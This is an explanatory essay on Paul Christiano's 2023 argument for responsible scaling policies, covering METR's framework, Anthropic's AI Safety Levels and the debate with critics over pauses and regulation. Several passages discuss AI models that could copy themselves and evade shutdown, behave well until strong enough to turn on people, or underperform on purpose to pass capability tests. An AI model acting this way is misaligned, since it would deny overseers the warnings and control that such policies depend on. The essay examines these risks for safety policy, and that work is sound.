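# Paul Christiano's case for responsible scaling policies as a step towards regulation

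## What responsible scaling policies were in October 2023

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a published document in which an AI developer states what protective measures different AI capabilities would require, and when it would stop until those measures are in place. "Scaling" means making AI systems more capable, mainly by training them with more computing power. Protective measures include security against theft of the model, safeguards against misuse, and evidence that the model is safe. The AI company Anthropic adopted the first RSP in September 2023. A month later Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), argued that such policies reduce the risk of a catastrophe and help bring about regulation.

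Christiano was joining a public debate about whether to pause AI development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories carried on. Pause advocates, who want development of the most capable ("frontier") AI to stop now and not only when a model triggers some test, kept campaigning through the autumn. The British government was preparing the first AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and companies at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and had taken up the idea of an RSP under the name "responsible capability scaling". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the government's stance and described its own promise to pause as perhaps the most notable part of its policy.

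### What a policy was supposed to contain

The idea came from METR, then called ARC Evals, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its post of 26 September 2023, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, is the standard early account. In an RSP, a developer states how much capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling until those protections improve.

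METR wanted a good policy to have five parts. *Limits* are the specific observations about dangerous capabilities that would show, or strongly suggest, that further scaling is unsafe. (A level of dangerous ability that triggers stricter measures is called a capability threshold.) *Protections* are the measures a developer needs to contain the risk. *Evaluation* is the testing that should catch early warning signs promptly. *Response* is what the developer does if a model passes a limit and the protections can't be improved quickly enough. The developer must be prepared to pause, and to treat any dangerous model it already has with enough caution. *Accountability* covers how outsiders can check that the developer keeps its word, how third parties can criticise the policy, and what stops the developer from changing it hastily or secretly.

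METR used biological weapons as an illustration. Some biologists feared that future language models would guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory work that now takes expertise. Users might get such a model to help them, so its developer should not deploy it, even to its own staff, without monitoring, restrictions and very reliable refusals. Thieves might also copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run it without restrictions. A developer that cannot prevent this should secure the weights as well as it can and build no more models with such capabilities until its security is good enough. A developer that can prevent both misuse and theft may continue, which matters because the same capabilities are likely to be useful in medical research.

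METR thought the protections needed for some imaginable systems were very far off. If an AI could cause human extinction, or automate AI research and so set off a rapid acceleration, an RSP might commit the developer to pausing indefinitely.

RSPs were attractive partly for political reasons. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous and someone who thinks it is too early to worry can both accept a rule that stops development if tests find dangerous capabilities and lets it continue if they do not. METR said that this works only if the tests are accurate. It admitted that the science of such tests was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building ones that catch real warnings without constant false alarms. On 26 October METR revised its post because readers worried that it presented RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate pause if the world could reliably achieve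 one.

### Anthropic's version 1.0

Anthropic (2023) had put its own policy into effect on 19 September, a week before METR's post. The policy covered only catastrophes, which Anthropic defined as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model and impossible without it. Anthropic was concerned that people might deliberately misuse a model, for instance to make weapons or mount cyberattacks, or that a model might act and spread on its own in ways its makers did not intend.

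The structure of Anthropic's policy loosely followed the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous biological materials. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) was a numbered tier of protective measures for models with particular capabilities. Anthropic separated the measures it needed before training or storing a model from those it needed before anyone inside or outside the company used it.

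| Level | Capabilities of the model | Before training or storing it | Before using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No plausible risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program or a language model from 2018 | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous ability, too unreliable to be useful in practice; Anthropic put its Claude 2 here | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Usage rules, refusal training, detection of misuse |
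| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | Security against most non-state attackers; a definition of ASL-4 and tests for it | Intensive attempts by experts to get dangerous help out of the model, all of which must fail; automated detection |
| ASL-4 | For Anthropic to define before training ASL-3 models | Open | Open |

A model could reach ASL-3 through either misuse or autonomy, and Anthropic had defined the autonomy threshold much more precisely. It listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to build a working imitation of Anthropic's own service that steals customers' access keys, and another was to write a worm that uses a language model to spread across badly protected machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, at a cost of up to about $1,000 a try,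 and it crossed the threshold if it passed half the tasks, which meant three of the five. Anthropic described the tasks as placeholders that it would almost certainly change.

Anthropic had no numerical threshold for misuse. Its criterion was that access to the model would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic had chosen to tackle biological weapons first, and was still working out with biosecurity experts what the criterion meant and how to test for it.

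Both criteria applied to what a model could do after further work costing less than 1% of its original training. Anthropic reasoned that someone who stole a model could almost certainly train it to stop refusing dangerous requests for less than that, so a capable model would fall under ASL-3 even if it normally refused them.

At ASL-3, Anthropic promised that non-state attackers would be "unlikely to be able to steal model weights" and that states could not do so "without significant expense". The promise about non-state attackers excluded around ten groups with state-level resources or backing, and the one about states still allowed that a government willing to pay could take the model. Even so, the company expected ASL-3 to be hard to meet and thought it might become a binding constraint within a year or two.

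Anthropic's policy left the levels above ASL-3 mostly undefined. The company compared its position to "building the airplane while flying it" and promised to define each level before training models at the one below. It guessed that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in some major area such as cyberattacks, or be able to copy itself and evade shutdown in the real world until people made a focused effort to stop it, or give a massive boost to a malicious AI programme. To hold such a model, the company would probably need security that made theft prohibitively costly for states, even with help from its own employees and from the model itself. It would also need an "affirmative case", meaning positive evidence that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a catastrophe. Anthropic did not know how to produce such evidence in 2023.

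### When the model is ready before the security

The pause commitment is the part of the policy that constrains the developer. It is a promise to halt training or deployment if the required protective measures are not ready.

Anthropic measured training in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that a model of that ability would have taken without any improvement in technique. It tested for the next safety level whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and also every three months. It aimed to design the tests so that models would start passing them early, leaving a sixfold buffer in effective compute before the level of real concern. Suppose a model begins to pass the ASL-3 autonomy tests at 100 units of effective compute and would become a true ASL-3 model at 600. The model doesn't pass when tested at 99 units. At the next test, at 396 units, it passes three of the five tasks.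 Training has by then gone well past the 100 units at which the model could first pass, but is still short of 600.

Suppose the security team can keep out casual intruders but not a competent criminal group. Training then has to stop while Anthropic's staff examine whether the tests were too cautious. If they were, and the model is nowhere near ASL-3, the company writes new tests, updates the policy and resumes. If the model is close, training stays paused until the ASL-3 security is in place and the company has defined ASL-4. If the model had already passed the 600 mark, staff would lock down the weights at once, and the chief executive and the head of information security would meet to decide whether to delete them. Customers would keep the older models throughout, and Anthropic committed to managing its finances so that it could afford the pause.

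This commitment is unusually concrete, but it has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic ran and interpreted the tests itself, and could replace a test that a model had just passed if its own board approved. External audits appear only in the sketch of ASL-4. Second, the sixfold buffer was less reliable than it appears. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence.

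### Two ways out

If only careful developers make and keep promises like this, they slow down while careless ones continue scaling quickly. METR therefore suggested an escape clause that lets a developer relax its commitments if less careful rivals keep scaling. The developer would first have to believe that the risk from others' scaling was unacceptably high, and to have exhausted every other means of preventing it, including intensive advocacy for regulation. Then, in METR's words, "in some scenarios they may continue scaling themselves". It would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause, that its scaling was no longer safe, and that AI systems, including its own, now posed an immediate risk of catastrophe. It would also keep working with governments to limit all developers, itself included.

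Anthropic's policy included a narrower exception. The company could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in "a situation of extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help in the defence. It would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governmental authorities, and would publish its reasons as far as it could.

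The two clauses differ in a more ordinary case, where a commercial rival trains a dangerous model behind poor security. METR's clause could cover that, but Anthropic's could do so only if someone read "clearly bad actor" very broadly. Anthropic had also ruled out a milder form of the same excuse. When it measured how much danger a model added, it would leave other companies' language models out of the comparison, so that a rival's recklessness could not make its own acceptable.

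Under either clause, though, the developer itself judges whether it applies. Anthropic could also amend the whole policy with its board's approval, and in February 2026 it introduced what it called a "comprehensive rewrite".

### Christiano's part in it

Christiano helped develop the ideas behind these documents. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their output. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, where METR began as ARC Evals. The early ARC Evals home page listed Beth Barnes as running the project and Christiano as one of its two advisers; METR's *Paul Christiano* adds that he sat on METR's board. In the September post, METR credited him with "much of the intellectual content and design" of RSPs. Anthropic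 wrote that its commitments were in the spirit of the framework he and ARC Evals were developing, and it had consulted them on the autonomy tests.

Christiano was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust at the time. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists him among the first five trustees, whom the company's board chose for one-year terms. The Trust can elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and the company expected it to elect a majority of them within four years. Interviewing him in 2023 for *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presented him as the leader of the push for RSPs and raised the Trust's power over Anthropic's board. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy also required the board to consult the Trust before changing the text, and the company to send it the results of safety tests. So Christiano was publicly defending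 a policy that he had helped to inspire and had some part in overseeing. Anthropic had set up the Trust so that its members had no financial interest in the company, but he did have his own work to defend, since he had recently been spending time on developing and promoting the idea of RSPs.

He gave up the trusteeship in April 2024 to enter government, according to an Anthropic notice reproduced in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. On 16 April the US commerce secretary named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, NIST). His job there was to design and run tests of frontier models for capabilities that bear on national security (*Paul Christiano (Fed)*, NIST). In September 2026, while still a senior technical adviser at the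 institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation stated that in his government role he would stay out of all model evaluations and all matters concerning OpenAI.

In October 2023, Christiano argued that sufficiently good RSPs could dramatically reduce the risk of catastrophe. He thought even a preliminary one like Anthropic's helps, because it makes protective measures more urgent and a pause more likely if they are late. He held that voluntary policies are no substitute for regulation, because some developers will not adopt them, oversight of the rest will probably be inadequate, and the public should demand more safety than companies are likely to volunteer. But he thought that developers adopting RSPs at that time made effective regulation more likely, and he would have had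 significant reservations about RSPs if he had believed the opposite.

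## Christiano's claim that good policies would greatly reduce risk

Christiano's argument in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (October 2023) started from the premise that AI developers were not ready for very powerful systems. They lacked the scientific understanding to deploy superhuman AI without considerable risk, and their security and internal controls were not good enough even to train it safely. If protective measures never improved, the only question would be when to pause development. He thought the safest course in an ideal world was to pause immediately. But he judged the risk in 2023 low enough that a company or country could defensibly continue if it had a good enough plan for detecting and responding to rising danger.

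Christiano wanted RSPs to supply that plan. He thought people would probably see stronger signs of dangerous capabilities before a catastrophe. If a developer had already set realistic requirements for the protective measures those signs would call for, it would either put the measures in place or clearly fall short and stop. Without such a policy, a developer could keep promising to improve safety at some unspecified time.

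For this to work, the warning has to come early enough and people have to act on it. Christiano worried much more about whether people would act. In the comments under his post, he wrote that managing risks seemed extremely difficult even once they had appeared, and that almost all of the danger came from failing to manage them.

One commenter, who had helped draft the method for Anthropic's autonomy tests, agreed with nearly all of this but distinguished what one company can defend from what the world should do. The commenter saw perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone could overcome the key limitations of existing AI agents with better supporting software and some further training. For that reason, the commenter said they would not be scaling up the current systems if they were in charge of the world.

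### His verdict on Anthropic's policy

Christiano called version 1.0 of Anthropic's RSP "a significant step in the right direction" and wanted other developers to adopt something at least as good, but he also thought it was far from ideal. He listed four components he valued and four he hoped would improve, and the two lists match almost item for item.

| | What he valued | What he wanted improved |
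|---|---|---|
| Tests | Concrete results that would move Anthropic to ASL-3 | Better tests with a clearer relationship to risk; these were "extremely rough and preliminary" |
| Security | A concrete goal for protecting model weights at ASL-3, with the measures Anthropic expected to need | Audits and simulated attacks that would give outsiders confidence; as far as he knew, nobody had worked these out |
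| Approval | A duty to publish a definition of ASL-4 and tests for it, with board approval, before scaling past ASL-3 | Effective independent oversight of changes to the policy, beyond publication and a board vote |
| ASL-4 | Early guidance on what would trigger it and what protective measures it would need | More clarity, or at least a defined process for deciding whether a set of measures is adequate |

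Christiano thought the probability that the ASL-3 threshold was early enough to trigger before an irreversible catastrophe was "well over 90%". His estimate did not cover whether Anthropic's security would be ready when the threshold triggered, or whether the company would stop if it was not. The commenter who had worked on the tests basically agreed with him, but said that much depended on how hard the testers tried. They had to keep to the policy's low pass mark and generous budget, and first train the model on similar tasks. The commenter also invited critics to argue that a fourfold growth in effective compute between tests was too much. Christiano saw a "small but non-negligible risk" even below ASL-3, and would himself have voted for a lower threshold, or for stricter measures on any system bigger than LLaMA, a language model that Meta had released that February.

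ASL-4 was the largest gap. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, discussed it with Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a dialogue from the same month. Greenblatt was not very worried about ASL-3 models, so he considered the ASL-4 measures the important part, and Anthropic had in effect only promised to define those later. He thought there was about a 60% chance that Anthropic would produce ASL-4 tests and some specific measures within two years, if no model reached ASL-3 in that time. Habryka roughly accepted the figure but was alarmed by the remaining 40%. In that case, he said, the policy would have relieved pressure on Anthropic over building dangerous AI without the important part ever being delivered.

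### What a tenfold reduction assumes

Christiano's boldest claim was that a very good RSP, implemented effectively, could bring "perhaps a 10x reduction" in risk. METR had said only that widespread adoption of high-quality RSPs would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe compared with business as usual.

The tenfold figure assumes a policy far better than the one Anthropic had, and that developers carry it out well. In the comments, Christiano added that he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development", with export controls against countries that refused to join. He also said he was implicitly assuming political will on the scale that a global moratorium would need, though he still thought very good RSPs would take significantly less than a moratorium begun in 2023. His figure therefore describes a world with strong regulation built on such policies.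 He gave no estimate for voluntary policies, including Anthropic's.

His example of what would remain, a 1% risk of extinction, implies a risk of about 10% to begin with. From that baseline:

- Christiano's tenfold cut leaves 1%.
- Greenblatt thought a fivefold cut "pretty doable", which leaves 2%.
- A sceptical commenter on Christiano's post settled on a cut of about 1.25-fold, which leaves 8%.

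Starting from a 10% risk, a tenfold reduction leaves 1% and a fivefold reduction leaves 2%, a difference of one percentage point. The sceptic expected even very good policies to lower the risk only to 8%. Greenblatt's baseline was somewhat higher than Christiano's, so he did not expect RSPs to bring the risk down to 1%.

Christiano admitted that a lot of risk would remain even by his own estimate. He thought people could reasonably complain that private companies that cause a 1% risk of extinction are not being "responsible". He also thought a more pessimistic person might still put the risk at 10% or more even if every developer followed a very good RSP.

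A tenfold cut in risk means averting nine in ten of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Christiano explained that the number reflected his odds of getting clear evidence of danger before a catastrophe, assuming very good implementation. Suppose the evidence arrives in time in nine cases out of ten, but governments and companies respond adequately in only half of those. They then avert 45% of the catastrophes, and a 10% risk falls to 5.5%, which is less than a twofold cut. Christiano thought the response was the hard part, so the tenfold figure is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

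### If alignment is too hard for a pause to help

The sceptic called the tenfold claim "wild". They argued that whether AI goes well depends largely on how hard alignment turns out to be, and that the difficulty is unlikely to fall within the range of effort people would make in fairly normal circumstances. They thought even near-perfect tests would lead at most to a pause of a few years, which would not change much. They also forecast that even a strong international treaty would lower the risk of catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%, but said in a March 2026 edit to the thread under *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that this was no longer their view.

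Christiano replied that if alignment proved extremely difficult, a very good RSP would in effect require a much longer pause. He did not know whether the world could sustain one, but he thought it much more feasible with good safety standards already in place and significant evidence of danger. He added that circumstances would not be normal once safety concerns had halted a $10 trillion industry for years. He estimated that high effort on the problem could be a thousand times greater than low effort. He also expected that researchers could get much more work out of AI systems while taking extreme but achievable precautions. If all this failed to solve alignment, he thought a world that understood the risk well might still have perhaps a 50% chance of holding off for many years, until another technology or institutional change altered the situation.

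The sceptic also doubted that any intervention has such a large effect. Another commenter pointed to the regulation of nuclear power, medicines and workplaces, citing a Wikipedia figure that put fatal accidents at work about 17 times lower in the Netherlands than in the United States. The commenter did not know what caused the gap, so the figure is weak evidence for what regulation can do. Still, the sceptic withdrew the general doubt about interventions and raised their estimate of the reduction in risk from about 1.15-fold to 1.25-fold.

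Christiano and the sceptic did not settle their main disagreement. The sceptic first guessed that a thousandfold increase in effort would remove only about 5% of the risk, and later thought 20% reasonable. Christiano strongly disagreed that so much effort and a pause of many years could achieve so little. The sceptic asked whether anyone knew of research on how difficult alignment was likely to be. Neither had any to cite, and both relied on intuition.

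They also disagreed about how accurate the tests must be. Christiano said a standard is good enough if it identifies more than 90% of unsafe cases as unsafe, even if it can't reliably sort systems into safe and unsafe. The sceptic thought 90% was too low, and pointed out that a higher bar means a longer pause. That makes Christiano's figure harder to reach, because a stricter standard catches more dangerous systems but requires more political will, which he already considered scarce.

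### Dangers the tests would miss

Christiano invited critics to point out concrete ways in which RSPs fail to manage risk. One commenter asked whether "an unknown unknown causes a catastrophe" would count. The commenter argued that this possibility was reason enough to stop scaling unless developers, who should bear the burden of proof, could show that more scaling would help with safety. Anthropic foresaw an affirmative case for safety at ASL-4, but this would not satisfy the commenter if it amounted to saying that the company had dealt with every known problem and did not expect others.

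Christiano agreed that unknown dangers are a "totally valid basis for concern". But he replied that nobody can shift the burden of proof "by fiat", and that a developer would stop only after someone had convinced governments and developers that such dangers could cause a catastrophe. He thought RSPs helped because a specific promise is easier to scrutinise than a vague one. His reply addresses how to persuade people, but mostly doesn't address the commenter's argument for stopping.

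The commenter accepted that a specific conversation was much better than none, but feared it would lead to overconfidence. If developers design protections around a published list of problems, success on the list is little evidence that the protections can handle problems nobody has listed. Regulators who started from RSPs might likewise respond only to dangers for which they had concrete new evidence. The commenter wondered about keeping some known problems secret, to see whether safety measures also solved problems their designers had not known about.

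Habryka was more worried about dangers that people had already described but could not detect. In a comment on METR's proposal, *ARC Evals: Responsible Scaling Policies*, he asked what protective measures would help against an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on people. He feared that developers under such a policy would train AI to seem less dangerous until it was too powerful or too widespread to stop. He thought a threshold would help only if nobody could game it. In his dialogue with Greenblatt, he granted that one could roughly find the scale at which an ordinary system becomes dangerous, but he did not think this was possible for systems that companies had shaped, under enormous commercial pressure, to get past a particular test.

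Greenblatt thought reasonably good tests could rule out that a model had reached ASL-4, even if a deceptive model tried to underperform. He thought it was much harder to show that an ASL-4 model was safe to use, and he did not claim that even the tests for ruling out ASL-4 would work on a model heavily trained to look incapable. In a later review of the dialogue he was somewhat more cynical. He no longer expected companies to commit in advance to tests that they could not cheat, and preferred that a third party examine the evidence, including internal knowledge, and publicly state the level of risk. Christiano's argument depends on tests to give warning of dangerous capabilities, and they would not do so if a model could hide those capabilities or a developer trained it to hide them.

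A commenter recalled that Christiano had elsewhere put a 15% probability on humanity "messing it up in some other way" during a period of rapid technological change, for instance by creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. The commenter asked whether a very good RSP would cut that risk tenfold too. Christiano answered that he did not think an RSP could address these risks, and that very few AI policies would. If the 15% is simply added to the 10% baseline used above, a tenfold cut in the baseline alone lowers the total from 25% to 16%, or by about a third. Christiano allowed that a pause could help by slowing technology down in general, but he doubted that anyone was getting much better prepared for such harms, so he expected extra time to have little effect. The commenter replied that a pause would allow time for the idea of preparing to catch on.

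### The comparison with ordinary risk management

Siméon Campos, who had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries and had worked on AI standards in European and international bodies, made a different kind of criticism. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, simeon_c (2023) compared METR's five parts with ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for risk management. In the usual procedure, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept, searches systematically for everything that might go wrong, and estimates the likelihood and severity of each risk. It then reduces the risks until they fall within the limit, monitors them, and reports to the people affected. Tests of what a model can do belong mainly to the monitoring step. Campos thought that RSPs used these tests in place of the earlier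 steps.

Campos's first complaint was that RSPs don't express any limit as a probability. Anthropic had written that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world. Campos replied that it matters a great deal whether this means 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, and he doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate anything below 1 in 1,000. METR had suggested a limit for biological weapons at the point where AI makes most people with a life sciences degree about as capable as specialists with doctorates. Campos asked why the limit was most of them, and whether 10% would be acceptable. US nuclear regulators, by contrast, require reactor designs to keep the frequency of core damage below one event in 10,000 years.

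Campos also found no systematic search for risks. The accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima surprised engineers, and he thought developers who tested for a short list of capabilities would miss other dangers, such as those that arise when several capabilities combine. He informally polled forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew on the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and got answers above 1% and as high as 5%. Anthropic expected to manage ASL-3 with measures it had already described, yet these yearly figures exceed the total risk that would remain after Christiano's tenfold reduction. Campos proposed that an independently chosen panel estimate risks such as the yearly chance that particular states would steal an ASL-3 model, and publish its method.

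Campos was harshest about METR's escape clause, which he called a "white knight clause that kills commitments". It lets a company race ahead because it trusts itself more than its rivals, and every AI company trusts itself more than its rivals. A duty to notify the state would deter little, he thought, if the state was so inactive that a company felt it had to step in. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weaker version. (The lead author of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was responsible for an impression that it had bound itself to pause unilaterally.)

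Campos's preferred alternative also has problems. He acknowledged that most people working on European standards consider the ISO documents weak, and that AI would need far more detailed ones. He wanted to keep much of the technical work in the RSPs, including METR's tests and safety margins, inside a conventional framework. Estimating the probability of extinction is also much harder than counting faults in reactors, though he noted that nuclear engineers began making such estimates when they too had few accidents to learn from.

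Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied within hours that he found Campos's post "very frustrating". He agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient, but said that people didn't disagree about that. He cared more about whether putting RSPs into law would make better regulation easier later, and he thought Campos had given that question one small paragraph. He did not address the missing probabilities or the missing search for risks in his reply. Christiano had conceded part of the point about probabilities before Campos made it, when he asked for tests with a clearer relationship to risk. He had also used the kind of figure Campos wanted, a 1% chance of extinction, to judge whether the policies deserved to be called responsible, but neither METR nor Anthropic had put such a figure in a policy.

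## Whether voluntary policies make regulation or a pause more likely

Christiano's case that RSPs help to bring about regulation can be laid out as four premises:

1. Voluntary action by companies is not enough, so governments will have to regulate.
2. Published policies make that easier. They give regulators a text to improve on, information about existing practice and working procedures, and they make strict precautions look legitimate.
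3. If companies don't adopt such policies, the likely result is less action on safety, not a pause.
4. A weak first step does not use up the chance of a stronger one.

Christiano argued for the first three. He left the last unstated, but Hubinger, who had helped to draft Anthropic's policy, defended it. The case fails without it, because a weak policy that used up the chance to pass a strong law would make regulation harder. Christiano said he would have significant reservations about RSPs if they made regulation harder. He also said that he was not a policy expert, but had the impression that people who knew more about policy broadly agreed with him.

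### How well companies keep voluntary promises

Hardly anyone in the debate thought voluntary action was enough. Christiano wrote that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately, because there was some risk of a catastrophe surprisingly soon. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023), two of his opponents at the campaign group Control AI, called voluntary commitments an "inappropriate and insufficient response" to the risk of extinction. Their proposals included a multinational consortium to put advanced AI under democratic oversight.

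Later evidence supports both sides. In 2023 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping them. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was 52%. The average for the commitment to secure model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Those zeros mean that outsiders couldn't check the companies' security, though a company could have protected its weights well and published nothing about it. Anthropic's pause commitment at ASL-3 depended more clearly on weight security than on any other measure.

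### What a published policy gives a regulator

A legislator who starts from nothing has to decide which dangers to test for, what result counts as a failure, and what the company must then do. If a developer has already published its answers, the legislator can criticise and tighten them. The developer's staff also gain experience running the tests and security reviews that many kinds of regulation would require. Christiano also expected the policies to build support for the idea that safe development can require serious precautions.

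Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a similar case that October. (He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.) He thought good AI regulation would be very hard to design, so he wanted someone to make a first attempt and learn from its faults. Like METR, he hoped that conditional pauses would attract a broad coalition. He acknowledged the risk that governments would not regulate, or would write RSPs into law and go no further.

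One commenter on Christiano's post thought this risk was the whole point of the policies. The commenter called them "safety-washing", meaning that they make dangerous work look safe, and said they supported regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. The commenter argued that if Anthropic and others lobbied governments to enforce their own framework, they would create a perception of safety and distract from harms already under way. A law copied from Anthropic's policy would leave those harms out, because the policy covered only catastrophes. The commenter did not name a government that had dropped a stricter rule because of an RSP, but Anthropic's policy was only a month old, so there had been little time for that to happen.

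Habryka feared that AI companies would gradually capture the people who might otherwise criticise them. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Greenblatt described Anthropic's policy as an "IOU on the most important questions", because the company had put off defining its ASL-4 measures. Habryka worried about who would still be able to hold the company to its promise when it came due. He said AI companies already employed most people working on AI safety, and he expected that if he didn't object now, too many careers and reputations would by then depend on getting along with the companies.

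Greenblatt replied that people could withhold full endorsement until the ASL-4 measures appeared, and he expected Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, ARC Evals and some Anthropic staff to hold the company to account. All three had ties to the company or to the policy, so naming them does little to address Habryka's worry about independence.

The two also discussed why a company would leave the hardest parts blank. Habryka distinguished a document that predicts what a company will do from one that binds it. He argued that a company that expects to be held to every word will avoid writing down anything that might really hurt it. Greenblatt thought it was mostly good that a published policy makes backsliding harder, and added that employees can cite a written rule when they object internally or blow the whistle. In his later review he wrote that AI companies "probably won't actually pause unilaterally",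 so voluntary RSPs have to help by building consensus or by motivating work on protective measures. On that view, the value of RSPs depends much more on whether they lead to regulation than on whether a company obeys its own pause commitment.

### The dispute over the name

Critics thought the name "responsible scaling policy" was misleading. They objected to "responsible" because the remaining risk might be far too high to deserve the word. Campos suggested that if experts put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, an honest name would be "catastrophic scaling". Another commenter predicted that the public would hear the phrase as an assurance that pushing ahead was as safe as possible, when in fact politicians had failed to coordinate.

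Some people were bothered more by the word "scaling". James Payor, whom Habryka quoted in the dialogue, said the name implies that there is no reason to just stop and that responsible scaling is possible. He liked much of the content, but thought the name made it harder to coordinate a halt. A more charitable commenter read the name as a promise to scale only when doing so is responsible.

Habryka proposed "Conditional Pause Commitments", under which companies would say when they would stop and resume. Greenblatt preferred this name to "RSP", but noted that it leaves out the protective measures, which help determine whether a pause is necessary. OpenAI called its own version a Risk-Informed Development Policy, on the grounds that capabilities can jump without much increase in scale.

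Christiano largely conceded the objection to the name. He wrote that "responsible scaling policy" might not be the right term, and that it would be bad if the word "responsible" gave a false sense of security or looked like an attempt to give one. He saw one advantage in the word, because a developer that publicly claims to be responsible is vulnerable when it can't defend the claim. But he cared more about the substance of the policies than about their name.

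### Christiano's view of a pause

Christiano thought a pause could do more than RSPs if it were global, long-lasting, effectively enforced and extended to the development and production of some kinds of computing hardware. But the world was not united around reducing catastrophic risk, and he thought such a pause was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. He also thought it would have major drawbacks, and he did not want it to be the only option.

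He was much less sure about a pause on large training runs in the West alone. Development might move to countries with laxer rules. Chipmakers would also keep producing better chips during the pause, so developers could catch up very quickly once it ended. If the computing power available for a training run doubled every year, then after a three-year pause a developer could train its next model with eight times as much as before, and people would have no chance to study the systems in between.

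The commenter who had accused RSPs of safety-washing said that this "hardware overhang" argument was poorly grounded. Companies invest in chip production because AI developers keep scaling, so a halt to scaling should slow chip production too. The commenter added that AI Impacts, a research group, had looked for historical analogues of such an overhang and found none. If the pause in the example cut growth in computing power to 20% a year, developers would have only about 1.7 times as much after three years. The size of the danger therefore depends on how much of the demand for chips comes from training larger models rather than running existing ones, and neither side gave an estimate. The objection also does not address Christiano's worry about laxer countries. He had claimed only that the effects of a Western pause would be ambiguous.

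Christiano didn't think governments should wait for a global agreement. If they shared his view of the risk, he wrote, they should already have policies that would often lead to temporary pauses in practice. These policies might require further protective measures before anyone trained a model larger than existing ones, or limit how fast the effective compute of frontier models could grow. Such rules would be considerably stricter than Anthropic's policy, which let training continue until a test result triggered ASL-3.

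### Were safety researchers hiding their real view?

Christiano said he had mostly seen people discuss voluntary RSPs in situations where the most likely alternative was less action. Some pause advocates replied that researchers like him had helped to make a pause unlikely by not asking for one. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, made this charge in a post that said "the loudest silence is from Paul Christiano". They said many people in AI safety privately believed that progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people at most tasks) should stop, but publicly supported something milder to seem reasonable. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, and complained that companies then used it to dismiss people who did call for a stop. They reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used the RSP to present a moratorium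 as the most extreme version of an extreme position.

Christiano's post appeared at about the same time and said that pausing immediately would be safest in an ideal world. Karnofsky wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on improving general AI capabilities and on building more of the most useful hardware. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built it soon on something like the current course. He was unsure whether a partial pause would be good, and worried that people might take his not campaigning for a pause as opposition to one.

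A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post thought they had used the word "lying" too broadly. The commenter argued that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more achievable, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. Another commenter asked whether most people at the organisations in question believed that AGI progress should stop. If they didn't, Leahy and Alfour would be mistaking an ordinary disagreement for concealment.

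Hubinger agreed with Christiano that a sufficiently good pause would work, but did not think advocates should loudly proclaim this in public. He compared it to making climate scientists endorse the end of capitalism because that would solve climate change. A critic replied that people can say a policy would solve the problem without endorsing it, and can name a more achievable policy at the same time. Hubinger thought this was too nuanced for the general public. The critic then asked only that every detailed statement on AI policy mention that a pause would be better if it were achievable. That seems reasonable, since people who write and read detailed policy documents can handle the nuance. METR's revision of its own post on RSPs was a step in that direction.

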